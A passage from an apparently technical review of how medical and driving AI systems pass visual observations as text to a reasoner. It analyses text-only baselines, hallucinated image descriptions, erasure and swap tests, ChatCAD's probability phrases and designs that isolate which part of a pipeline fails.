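A model can also learn patterns across a whole benchmark that help it answer questions without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading image-capable models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

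### How a good score can hide a failed tool

Suppose a test includes 100 patients with a collapsed lung and 100 without. The reasoner receives each patient's history, which mentions sudden chest pain for 90 of the patients with a collapsed lung and 20 of the others. If the reasoner answers "yes" whenever the history mentions sudden chest pain and "no" otherwise, it is right for 90 + 80 = 170 patients, or 85%.

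The text-only baseline is the reasoner's score when it has the question and the history but no replies from the tool. If the tool fails and gives the same vague reply about every X-ray, the reasoner can still score 85% by using the history. Now suppose the tool is right for 90% of patients, whatever their history, and the reasoner follows its replies.

| Correct answers | All 200 patients | 170 whose history points to the right answer | 30 whose history misleads |
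|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool, reasoner uses the history | 170 (85%) | 170 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Working tool, reasoner follows its replies | 180 (90%) | 153 (90%) | 27 (90%) |

The overall scores differ by only five points, but the system with the failed tool is wrong about every patient whose history points to the wrong diagnosis, and these patients need the X-ray most. Comparing that system's 85% with the text-only baseline would show that the tool contributes nothing. A designer who compared it only with the 50% expected from guessing would conclude that the system works well.

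The earlier results for DeepSeek-R1 include a baseline with no image. On the MMMU benchmark, working with a small VLM raised the model's score by only 12.6 points over that baseline.

### What happens when the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This share overstates how much they could infer, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, in the test by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy without the images. Guessing alone would be expected to score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 38%.

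The instructions also affect the baseline. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without saying so. Models that were not told the image was missing often described one anyway. Gemini 3 Pro, asked repeatedly about missing medical images, often diagnosed urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. A vision tool that behaved this way after a failed upload would send the reasoner a detailed but invented description.

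In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the image with a blank placeholder rather than removing it. They chose 60 questions from an Italian exam for doctors, all of which explicitly required an image. Each question had a case description and five answer options. Four models answered every question ten times with the real image and ten times with the placeholder.

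| Model | Real image (%) | Blank placeholder (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0 | 79.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 5.6 |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest evidence of reliance on the image, but they also report that it came largely from refusals to answer. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but it does not show how much the model uses an image when it has one, so refusals should be counted separately. With only 60 questions, the scores have margins of error of roughly seven to eleven points.

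The other models often invented visual evidence. GPT-5-mini correctly diagnosed a complete heart block without the recording of the patient's heartbeat, and described specific features of the missing recording. A doctor who read the explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model had not seen the recording.

### Swapping and covering chest X-rays

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia and colleagues ran a more detailed audit with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. The paper's current version covers five vision-language models (VLMs), two language models without access to the images, and an image classifier. The better text-only model scored 55.3% and the best VLM 68.8%. The gap was 14.1 points on the questions that both answered.

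The text-only model still outscored two of the VLMs, but this mainly shows how poorly those two did. Given the test's composition, always answering "no" would score 52.0%. The text-only model answered "yes" to 92.6% of questions about whether a finding was present. It therefore scored 91.8% on a group of X-rays that all showed the finding, but its balanced accuracy was no better than chance on a group that included healthy cases.

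The main test swaps the X-ray for another patient's while keeping the question. If the new X-ray has the same correct answer, the model's answer should stay the same. If it has the opposite one, the answer should change. Among the questions a model answered correctly at first, let $u$ be the share of answers that stay the same after the first kind of swap, and $o$ the share that change after the second. The score is

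$$o - (1-u)$$

A model that always answers "yes" has $u = 1$ and $o = 0$, so it scores 0. A model that answers at random changes half its answers after either swap and also scores 0. A perfect model scores 1. Models that used the X-rays still kept about half of their correct answers after a swap that should have reversed them. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" for every X-ray.

Swapping in a different X-ray is more informative than removing the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the VLMs that used the images answered "no" to every question about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no". But even a swap cannot show that a model used the finding itself, because the two X-rays may also differ in other ways, such as the presence of medical devices.

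The researchers also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. The systems that used the images changed only 6.3% to 33.5% of their correct answers, but two radiologists who took the same test changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. The systems' low rates therefore do not necessarily mean that they relied on the wrong part of the image. Evidence often remains outside the marked region, and one of the radiologists considered only 50 of 100 markings accurate.

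On 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without, these two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored 50% to 73%. An earlier version of the study, with nine systems and slightly different questions, had more alarming results. The best VLM scored only 5.7 points higher than the text-only model, whose accuracy could not be distinguished from a radiologist's. But the comparison with the radiologist was unfair because all 80 X-rays showed the finding, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

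### Erasing a lesion

A blacked-out rectangle looks unnatural, and a model might react to the rectangle rather than to the missing evidence. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) instead filled in each lesion to look like the surrounding tissue. For each case, they also made a control image by editing a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact. The images came from colonoscopy, X-rays, ultrasound, MRI and CT.

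The researchers' main score is the share of erased images for which a model no longer reports the finding, minus the same share for the control images. A model scores 0 if it always gives the same answer or reacts equally to any edit. The table compares the best and worst of nine commercial models with MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on edited images.

| Model | Correct on images with a lesion (%) | Still reported the erased lesion (%) | Main score (points) |
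|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 26.9 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9 | 9.6 | 75.8 |

The two Gemini models were almost equally accurate on images with a lesion, but when the lesion was erased, one still reported it 20 percentage points more often than the other. A test without erased images would not have shown this difference.

Some of these reports were reasonable, because the erasure did not always work. Specialists who did not know which images were edited saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images. On the other 20, which the specialists judged free of the finding, the nine commercial models still reported it 43.3% of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points. More radiologists are reviewing the images, so these figures may change.

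When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 images with plain grey ones, all nine models requested a better image and none reported a finding. This differs from the invented descriptions in *Mirage*, perhaps because the instructions explicitly allowed such requests. Passing a blank-image test shows that a model's answers depend on the image, but not that they always depend on the lesion. These same models often reported a lesion after it had been removed from the image.

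MedScope-4B's advantage may be limited to edited images. It did no better than its base model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, where each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without, both from the same patient.

### Explanations that survive a change of image

A written explanation that mentions visual details does not prove that the model used them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested this with 400 medical questions and three versions of one VLM: the original, one further trained on medical text, and one further trained on medical images and text. Each version answered the questions with the real image, with a grey image and with a random image from the same benchmark.

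The version trained on images was the most accurate, at 58.8% compared with 56.5% for the original. But it changed its answer least often when given a random image. It did so 39.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original and 50.0% for the version trained on text. All three versions made new visual claims in 68% to 74% of their responses. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer after the image changed.

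Zafar and colleagues call these cases hallucinated visual reasoning, but the same answer can be correct for both images, which is also a problem for Ask4VG's risk score. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, even a perfect model would change its answer only about half the time when given a random image. Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem in their swaps because they know whether the answer should change.

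### Testing a reasoner by altering the replies

The same tests can show whether a text-only reasoner uses the vision tool's replies. The designer keeps the question and the patient's history fixed and changes the tool's replies.

| Change | Expected result if the reasoner uses the replies properly |
|---|---|
| Withhold all replies | It declines, or answers from the history and says so |
| Use replies about another patient with the same condition | The answer stays the same |
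| Use replies about another patient without the condition | The answer changes, unless the history strongly supports the original one |
| Reverse the decisive reply | The answer changes, or the reasoner notices a conflict |
| Reverse an irrelevant reply | The answer stays the same |

The tool's recorded replies about another patient may not fit the reasoner's questions. A simple solution is to give the tool the other patient's X-ray and let the conversation run normally. The two patients should be similar in age, sex and history, or the reasoner may detect a mismatch unrelated to the diagnosis.

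It is best to reverse a single reply near the end of a recorded conversation. For the collapsed lung, the designer could change the reply about the thin white line from "yes" to "no" and ask the reasoner for a final answer. If the answer stays the same, the reasoner may not have used the reply, or the other replies may have provided enough evidence. To find out which, the designer can also reverse the other replies that support the diagnosis.

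Some studies report a language model's score without the image, which is equivalent to withholding the vision tool's replies. But no published study appears to have given a text-only medical reasoner the tool's replies about another patient's image, or reversed a decisive reply.

The closest work is by Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*. They tested text-only models that check a statement about a patient's X-ray against the radiologist's report and a cited passage from a reference work. The model should accept the statement only if both support it. Existing tests remove or replace the cited passage but leave the report unchanged, so a model that ignores the report can pass them. A simple word-based program that never received the report passed them and separated valid statements from invalid ones better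 than any of the untrained language models.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore trained models on pairs of examples with the same statement and passage but different patients' reports. These models accepted only 23.9% of AI-written statements that contradicted the report. Models trained without contradictory reports accepted 83.0%, even though they had passed the existing tests. Testing a reasoner only by withholding a vision tool's replies could miss a similar problem, because the reasoner may respond to the presence of replies without using their information about the patient.

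### When it is right to use other information

Doctors consider a patient's history when they read a scan, and a reasoner that ignored it would make worse decisions. Felizzi and colleagues point out that models with strong textual reasoning may cope better with poor images but may miss findings that contradict the text. Relying on the history becomes a problem when it prevents good evidence from the image from changing the answer.

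In the worked example, 90 of the 110 patients with sudden chest pain have a collapsed lung, so the history alone gives an 82% chance of one. The tool is right 90% of the time, both for patients with a collapsed lung and for those without. If it reports that the lung has not collapsed, the odds fall from 4.5 to 4.5 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.5, and the chance falls to 33%. This adjustment uses the history properly, but a reasoner that stays at 82% whatever the tool reports is not using the X-ray.

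Information other than the image must also be valid outside the test. Sudden chest pain is linked to a collapsed lung in real patients, whereas a clue in the answer options exists only in the test. Even a real pattern can mislead if it is less common elsewhere. On questions from a second hospital, the text-only model in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues scored lower than a program that always answered "no", because its tendency to answer "yes" no longer fitted the data.

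The explanation should also identify where the evidence came from. In one case from Felizzi and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed a harmless skin growth without the image. The text described an older man with several rough, brown, clearly outlined growths, so the diagnosis was a reasonable inference. But GPT-4o also cited small pores and cysts in the growth, which the researchers list as features of the image, not clues in the text. The inference would have been more trustworthy if GPT-4o had cited only the description.

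An answer based only on the patient's history doesn't help a doctor who already knows that history and wants independent evidence from the X-ray. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 82%, and the system answers "yes" only because it read the same history. If the doctor treats this answer as a separate finding that is right 90% of the time, the estimate rises to about 98%, even though the answer added no new information about the patient.

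## Systems that pass medical and driving observations on as text

Several research groups have built complete systems that use written observations to reach medical decisions, and others have studied related designs for planning, driving and personal safety. Of the systems below, only AMANDA combines a text-only reasoner, restricted questions and a clinical task. The others share part of this design, such as a fixed form for the observations or decisions based on text alone.

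### From a probability to a phrase

*ChatCAD* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), one of the first medical systems of this kind, ran each chest X-ray through two image networks. One gave a probability for each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and the other drafted a report. Fixed rules turned the probabilities into sentences, and GPT-3 or ChatGPT revised the draft to take account of these sentences. The language model received only text and sent no queries to the image networks.

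Wang and colleagues first tried giving the language model the raw scores, but it tended to repeat every number, and radiologists rarely put such numbers in a report. They then wrote one rule that replaces each score with a graded phrase, and another that names only the diseases that score above 0.5, or writes "No Finding" if there are none. In *ChatCAD+*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the system to dental X-rays and knee MRI scans, and recommended the graded phrases.

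| Classifier's score for pneumonia | What the language model reads |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No sign of pneumonia |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | Small possibility of pneumonia |
| 0.5 to just under 0.9 | Patient is likely to have pneumonia |
| 0.9 or more | Definitely have pneumonia |

If one patient scores 0.51 and another 0.79, the language model reads the same sentence about both, although the two scores can call for different decisions. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that pneumonia is present in 51% of patients who score 0.51 and 79% of those who score 0.79. The odds of pneumonia are then 0.51/0.49 ≈ 1.04 and 0.79/0.21 ≈ 3.76. Suppose also that both patients have a normal blood test, and that this result is three times as common in people without pneumonia as in people with it. The test divides the odds by three:

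$$\frac{1.04}{3} \approx 0.35 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3.76}{3} \approx 1.25$$

The chance of pneumonia is now 26% for the patient who scored 0.51 and 56% for the patient who scored 0.79. A doctor with the scores could treat the two patients differently, but the language model can't distinguish between them because it receives identical text about both.

The rule also exaggerates small differences, since 0.49 becomes a "small possibility" and 0.51 becomes "likely". The rule that names only diseases scoring above 0.5 produces the same text for 0.51 and 0.99. Passing on the number along with the phrase would avoid both problems, but only if the number is a reliable estimate of probability. ChatCAD's classifier was trained on one collection of X-rays and tested on another, so its scores may have been poorly calibrated.

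The published results do not show how much the graded phrases reduce accuracy, because the main ChatCAD experiments used the coarser rule. On 300 X-rays, the system with ChatGPT found 72.6% of the conditions on average, compared with 38.2% for the report-writing network alone. The share of reported conditions that were present fell from 61.6% to 54.9%. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air, the system found 98% of cases, but more than half of its reports of the condition were false alarms.

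The comparison leaves out the classifier's own score, so the language model may have done little more than copy the classifier's findings into the report. But the choice of language model did affect the average F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. It rose from 0.47 with the smallest version of GPT-3 tested to 0.61 with ChatGPT, partly because nearly 40% of the smallest model's reports had no meaningful content.

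ChatCAD+ adds two more places where an error could enter. Before any diagnosis, a program decides the type of scan by comparing the image with short text descriptions, and a mistake could send a knee scan to a chest classifier. The language model also receives three similar reports about other patients as examples of style, and it could conceivably copy a finding from them.

### Diagnosis from a free description

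Letting the vision tool write freely avoids fixed phrases. McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* after finding that the wording of closed questions could change a model's answers. They wanted to know whether the models had picked up more from the images than their short answers showed. Each of the four small VLMs described 400 images twice, once for the general request and once for the disease-specific one. GPT-5.1 then made three diagnoses from each description, using differently worded instructions each time, for a total of 9,600 diagnoses.

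McLaughlin and colleagues report gains of 10 to 23 points in F1 score on the tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gemma's score rose from 42 to 65 on skin cancer and from 54 to 65 on pneumonia.

Much of this improvement comes from how the study counted refusals. Gemma had declined 37% of the direct questions about skin cancer and 24% of those about pneumonia, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. On the questions it answered, its average F1 scores were 71 and 76, higher than GPT-5.1's scores from the descriptions. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 67 on these tests, because half of the images showed the disease. GPT-5.1 never declined, so it gave a diagnosis in the cases Gemma had refused, but there is little sign that these diagnoses were reliable.

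MedGemma rarely declined when it had to answer in one word, so its results allow a cleaner comparison.

| Task | Correct, direct answer (%) | Correct, from description (%) | F1, direct answer | F1, from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 79 | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| Pneumonia | 70 | 70 | 59 | 64 |
| Skin cancer | 58 | 55 | 60 | 67 |
| Breast cancer in tissue | 51 | 51 | 38 | 43 |

The F1 score rose on every task, but accuracy improved only on brain tumours, the easiest task. On skin cancer, GPT-5.1 caught more cancers mainly because it diagnosed cancer more often. The averages imply that it did so for roughly 46 of the 50 cancers and 41 of the 50 harmless moles.

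Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.1 was right only about half the time on breast tissue, the hardest task, which is about what guessing would achieve. Two of the three instructions for this task asked about "inter-ductal carcinoma" instead of invasive ductal carcinoma, the disease in the dataset. The wrong name may have lowered accuracy, but MedGemma did no better when direct questions used the correct one.

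Some of the necessary detail may be missing before the VLM starts its description. McLaughlin and colleagues measured how clearly the models' internal representations of the images separated diseased from healthy cases. Brain scans separated best and chest X-rays hardly at all. But this measure is only a rough guide to what a description can convey, because skin images separated better than chest X-rays but led to fewer correct diagnoses.

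### What better text could achieve

*Why Text Prevails* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well a model could do with much better text. Its abstract lists image captioning followed by text-only reasoning among the remedies explored, but the paper reports no results for it. In the Alzheimer's disease experiments, where the options were normal, mildly impaired or demented, the text consisted of patients' results on psychological and cognitive tests. In the chest X-ray experiments, it was an edited version of the written findings.

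GPT-4o classified 80.1% of the Alzheimer's cases correctly from the text, 12.8% from brain scans and 83.1% from both. On the chest X-ray task, which required naming exactly the right set of conditions, it scored 46.0% from text, 38.0% from images and 41.0% from both. Adding images sometimes lowered accuracy sharply. InstructBLIP, an older VLM, fell from 79.3% to 8.8% on the Alzheimer's task when it received scans as well as text.

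These results are better evidence about the text than about the images. Doctors rely heavily on cognitive tests to diagnose dementia, so the text nearly gives the answer. Dai and colleagues also put the scans at a disadvantage by using only three slices of each three-dimensional scan and shrinking them to 224 by 224 pixels. GPT-4o's 12.8% is well below the 33% expected from guessing. It rose to 57.3% when the prompt included three labelled examples, so the model had probably misapplied the categories. The study is evidence that a language model can reach good decisions from good text, but it does not show that a vision tool can write such text.

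### Follow-up questions to an imperfect medical tool

Wang and colleagues used AMANDA, with GPT-4o as its reasoner, to test whether questions can get more information out of a weak medical tool. They compared it with a system that reasons from captions and with IdealGPT, which asks general sub-questions. The table gives average scores on seven medical benchmarks.

| Medical VLM used as the tool (%) | VLM alone | Captions | IdealGPT | AMANDA |
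|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 42.1 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Med-InstructBLIP | 48.8 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Med-BLIVA | 48.2 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 62.3 |

Captions alone account for half to two-thirds of AMANDA's gain over the VLM. Compared with IdealGPT, AMANDA's fixed sequence from overall appearance to specific findings adds at most 1 to 5 points, because some of that difference may come from looking up facts in a biomedical database. The follow-up questions do seem to help, since removing them lowered scores on two of the benchmarks by 3.4 to 5.8 points, while removing the database lowered them by only 0.7 to 1.5 points.

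Some of the overall gain may have little to do with the images. On OL3I, a set of CT images, the three VLMs alone scored between 22.8% and 38.2%. AMANDA scored between 65.4% and 67.6% with each of them, and IdealGPT also scored 65.4% with LLaVA-Med. The scores may depend so little on the tool because GPT-4o gives the same answer to most questions. Sensitivity and specificity would show whether it does, but the published results give only accuracy. The tool clearly mattered on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, where removing its caption and first answer lowered accuracy by 19 to 35 points.

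Follow-up questions helped less with finding disease than with establishing simpler facts. On ProbMed, the benchmark that pairs real features with invented ones, AMANDA scored at least 83.8% with each of the three tools on questions about organs and conditions, but 54.0% to 64.4% on questions about abnormalities. Med-BLIVA scored 61.8% on abnormalities by itself and 61.2% with AMANDA.

Asking more follow-up questions did not always improve accuracy. In one test, AMANDA scored 68.8% with its stopping rule and 66.5% when it always ran three rounds. With the rule, it averaged 0.61 rounds, so at least 39% of the questions must have had no follow-up. Always running every round lowered accuracy on closed questions by 1.2 to 3.7 points but slightly raised scores on open ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that closed questions are more vulnerable to noise from extra reasoning.

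AMANDA gives the vision tool more influence than VISTA does. The tool, a medical VLM, answers the user's question before GPT-4o sends it any queries, so GPT-4o starts with the tool's answer as well as its observations.

### When written reasoning lowers medical accuracy

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* compared how models that receive the image perform when they answer at once and when they write out their reasoning first. On five medical benchmarks, written reasoning lowered each of the seven models' average accuracy, by 1.4 to 14.3 points, and lowered 34 of the 35 individual scores. On general benchmarks, it helped the one model whose results the paper shows.

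The researchers attribute the loss to the step from image to words, because later reasoning depends increasingly on the model's own description and less on the image. A text-only reasoner always relies on a description instead of the image. In support of this explanation, the researchers found that blurring the images hurt written reasoning more than direct answers. Replacing the images with black ones had the same effect, probably because direct answers depend more on clues in the question.

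To test whether better evidence would help, the researchers gave four models two aids on SLAKE: the dataset's own box around the relevant region and a stronger model's description of the image.

| Model (accuracy, %) | Direct, no aids | Written reasoning, no aids | Direct, both aids | Written reasoning, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 66.16 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 68.71 | 85.11 | 85.29 |
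| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 75.77 | 85.57 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 63.24 | 88.50 | 77.85 |

With both aids, written reasoning caught up with direct answers in three of the four models. The researchers call this a reversal, but written reasoning led by at most 0.2 points, which is closer to a tie. The fourth model, Hulu-Med, improved by 14.6 points but still did much worse with written reasoning than with direct answers.

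The answer format may explain part of the original loss. The direct prompt asked for a single word or phrase, while the reasoning prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a marked box. A model trained to give short answers could lose points on the reasoning prompt for reasons unrelated to the image. The two medical models, Lingshu and Hulu-Med, lost the most on average.

The descriptions alone improved the written reasoning of the two general models by 11 and 15 points, which is the most relevant result for a text-only reasoner. Wrong boxes and descriptions sharply reduced accuracy, even though the models still had the images. A designer would therefore probably gain more from improving the vision tool, for instance by directing it to the relevant region, than from making the reasoner think longer.

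### Observations written to fit a known diagnosis

In *Med-Agentic*, Zhou, Sheng and Shen (2026) trained a VLM to write observations under 14 headings, such as colour, density and margin, before giving a diagnosis. One model writes all of this with the image as input, although the output resembles a list of tool reports followed by a conclusion. Med-Agentic therefore shares only the clinical task and the fixed kinds of observation with the systems studied here, whose language models cannot see the image.

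Many of its training examples move from evidence to a conclusion, as a real diagnosis does, but were written with the conclusion already known. For some, Gemini-3-Flash received the dataset's labels and wrote reasoning to match. For others, a program took a confirmed diagnosis and put the annotated observations in a clinically plausible order. A model trained on these examples might likewise write observations to fit an answer it has already reached.

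Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence against this. When they withheld the diagnosis while preparing the training examples, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.2%. Deleting a relevant observation from the model's reasoning lowered accuracy to 61.8%, compared with 68.4% when they deleted an irrelevant one. The observations under the headings therefore affect the diagnosis but don't fully explain it. The model was usually right even after a relevant one was deleted, perhaps because it still had the image.

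Another version of Med-Agentic consults four specialist models as external tools. It scored 63.4% on familiar kinds of image and 43.3% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 69.7% and 56.5% for Med-Agentic. In 18.4% of its calls, the version with tools requested a kind of observation that the dataset's annotations did not support for that image, compared with 4.0% for Med-Agentic. The two versions also differed in their training, so the gap does not measure the effect of separating a reasoner from its tools. But unsuitable requests could be a bigger problem for a text-only reasoner, which may have no information about what kind of scan the tool was given.

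Accuracy also rose as the number of headings grew from two to 14, so a designer who restricts the kinds of question has a reason not to make the list too short.

### A planner that works from written reports

Outside medicine, a block-stacking puzzle clearly shows what a decision-maker without images can and cannot repair. In *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026) asked systems to plan the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Each arrangement appears in two photographs, one from the front and one from the side, and some blocks hide others.

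In this design, a VLM only lists the stacks in each photograph from bottom to top. A program combines the lists, and a conventional planner finds the moves. As in a restricted text-only system, the planner has no access to the image, and the reports have a fixed form. But the planner is a solver instead of a language model, and it cannot ask follow-up questions.

The two photographs often conflict. In one, a blue block may appear to rest on a red one, while in the other it appears to rest on a purple block hidden behind the red one. The program converts each list into claims about which block rests on which, then looks for the arrangement that satisfies the most heavily weighted claims without putting two blocks in the same place. It gives extra weight to claims that involve a block whose neighbours are not in dispute. If the purple block's neighbours are undisputed, the program places the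 blue block on it.

| Test (valid plans, %) | Gemma-4-31B plans alone | Gemma-4-31B reports, solver plans | Gemini 3.1 Pro plans alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro reports, solver plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views that conflict | 1 | 97 | 73 | 100 |
| 20 blocks | 2 | 22 | 29 | 100 |
| 100 blocks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 84 |

When the views conflicted and the models had to combine the photographs themselves, Gemma and another open model, Qwen3.5-122B, chose the right one only 50% to 61% of the time. The program chose correctly at least 99.8% of the time. Without the extra weight for undisputed blocks, the success rate with Gemma's reports fell from 97% to 80%. Explaining the puzzle's rules in the prompt barely helped the models, so the program's advantage did not come only from having information they lacked.

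The solver could not make up for placements missing from the reports. With 100 blocks, 92.3% of the placements in Gemma's reports were correct, but the reports covered only 9.7% of the true placements, and no plan succeeded. A smaller version of Gemma produced such poor reports that the solver succeeded in only 13% of the problems with conflicting views.

A medical tool's reply, like a reply about the puzzle, can be true and still omit the decisive detail. The omission is easier to detect in the puzzle, because Nguyen and colleagues gave the system a full list of the blocks, and a program could compare each report with it. No list of a patient's abnormalities exists in advance. A checklist of organs could reveal that a tool had skipped the heart, but not that it had missed a small nodule in a lung it described. Medicine also has few rules as strict as the rule that two blocks cannot occupy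 the same place, so a reasoner would settle conflicts between replies less reliably than the puzzle's solver does.

### A driving model that describes a hazard and does not stop

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that receives camera images, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. It resembles a text-only system only in that its written observations are supposed to influence its decision.

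In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. A simple classifier could tell almost without error from the model's internal representation of the images whether an obstacle was present, so the model had the necessary information. The model could also produce a safe plan, since the collision rate fell to 14.5% when Cercola and colleagues steered the path generator with the obstacle's exact position.

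The car's recent speed affected its planned travel distance far more than the images or the written reasoning did. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test does not isolate the effect of the text. To isolate that effect, the researchers replaced the written reasoning with reasoning from another example. This had a smaller effect than changing any of the other inputs they tested.

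They then tested whether the text could at least warn of hazards. A visual detector that uses the model's internal representation caught 71% of hazards and gave false alarms in 11% of ordinary scenes. The written reasoning caught 55%, with false alarms in 15%. Using both raised detection to 87% and false alarms to 18%. With a stronger visual detector, however, adding the text increased detection by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7. The text also didn't give the distance to the obstacle, which the car needs in order to brake at the right time. ChatCAD's phrases similarly leave out a number that could change the decision.

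In a text-only medical system, the patient's history could have the same effect as the car's speed does here. The reasoner might repeat a decisive finding but still give the diagnosis that the history suggested.

### Good descriptions and poor safety judgements

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EgoSafe*, tested whether models that describe a scene well also recognise danger in it. They staged 250 first-person videos of events such as thefts and fights, and made 11 altered copies of each, some darker or shakier. Each video has four questions in a fixed order: what is visible at the start, what then becomes hidden, what happened out of sight, and how the event ended. The models receive the video itself, so the test resembles a restricted text-only system only in its fixed questions.

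| Model | Similarity to reference answer | Key facts included | Reasoning score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.4 | 60.0 | 40.3 | 84.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 81.4 | 66.3 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.2 | 74.6 | 28.5 |
| People | 88.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 19.9 |

InternVL scored within about four points of GPT-5 on similarity to the reference answer but 22 points behind on reasoning. Choosing between them by the quality of their descriptions would therefore mean underestimating the difference. GPT-5 scored close to humans on the first and last questions but did worse on the two in between, so it did not always understand what had happened when it gave a correct verdict.

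The exact scores call for caution because GPT-5 graded all the models' answers, including its own, while people answered by choosing from a list of options. The calibration errors are also hard to interpret. MiniCPM-V 4.5 has an error of 92.0 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. An overconfident model can have an error that large only if it is right less than 8% of the time, which fits poorly with MiniCPM-V 4.5's reasoning score of 29.0.

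A separate reasoner might do better than these models if the description contained the right evidence. In one video, a man bends over to apologise for dropping a bottle and blocks the view of an open bag, while an accomplice's hand takes a wallet from it. Qwen3-VL described the wallet, the man leaning over and the blocked view, but it left out the accomplice's hand and wrongly stated that everything in the bag was still visible. A text-only reasoner given that description would have had no reason to suspect a theft.

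## Tests that show which part of a pipeline fails

When a text-only system gives a wrong diagnosis, its designer needs to know whether to improve the vision tool or the reasoner. The raters who sorted VISTA's wrong answers looked for the cause by reading the conversations. A more direct method is to replace one part with a perfect version, run the same cases again and count how many errors disappear. No published study appears to have done this for a text-only reasoner that questions a tool about medical images, but several have replaced parts of similar systems.

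### Replacing one part at a time

Suppose a system diagnoses 200 chest X-rays and gets 140 right. A radiologist then answers the reasoner's questions in place of the vision tool, and the system gets 170 right. Next, the designer puts the tool back and replaces the reasoner with a solver, a program that draws the best possible conclusion from the replies, and the system gets 150 right. With both replacements, it gets 196 right.

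| Correct diagnoses out of 200 | Actual reasoner | Perfect solver |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's replies | 140 | 150 |
| Correct replies | 170 | 196 |

Correcting the tool's replies removes 30 of the 60 errors and using the solver removes 10, so the designer should start with the tool. Making both changes removes 56 errors, 16 more than the sum of their separate effects. In those 16 cases, the tool may have missed the decisive sign, and the reasoner would have misread it anyway. The number of errors each change removes therefore depends on which is made first. Correcting the tool removes 30 errors if the reasoner stays as it is, but 46 if the solver is already in place. Reporting the error counts with neither change, with each change alone, and with both avoids this ambiguity.

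Four errors remain even when the vision tool and the language model are both perfect. These errors must come from the questions or the answer format. For example, Step-CoT's first six questions do not cover an enlarged heart.

Totals can also hide changes in both directions. Correct replies might fix 35 diagnoses but reverse five that the reasoner had gotten right by luck, and the total would show only a net gain of 30. The designer should therefore compare the results case by case.

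Both replacements are difficult in medicine. If the reasoner writes its own questions, a corrected reply can change the next question, so the radiologist has to answer during the conversation rather than in advance. The corrected replies may also be debatable, since clinicians often disagreed with Step-CoT's reference answers.

A solver is feasible if the questions are few and fixed. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of replies, and the designer can use a separate group of patients to make a table of the most common diagnosis for each set. The table also accounts for the tool's usual mistakes. If the tool often misses the white line of a collapsed lung, its "no" will have little effect on the diagnosis.

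### Correct readings or correct reasoning

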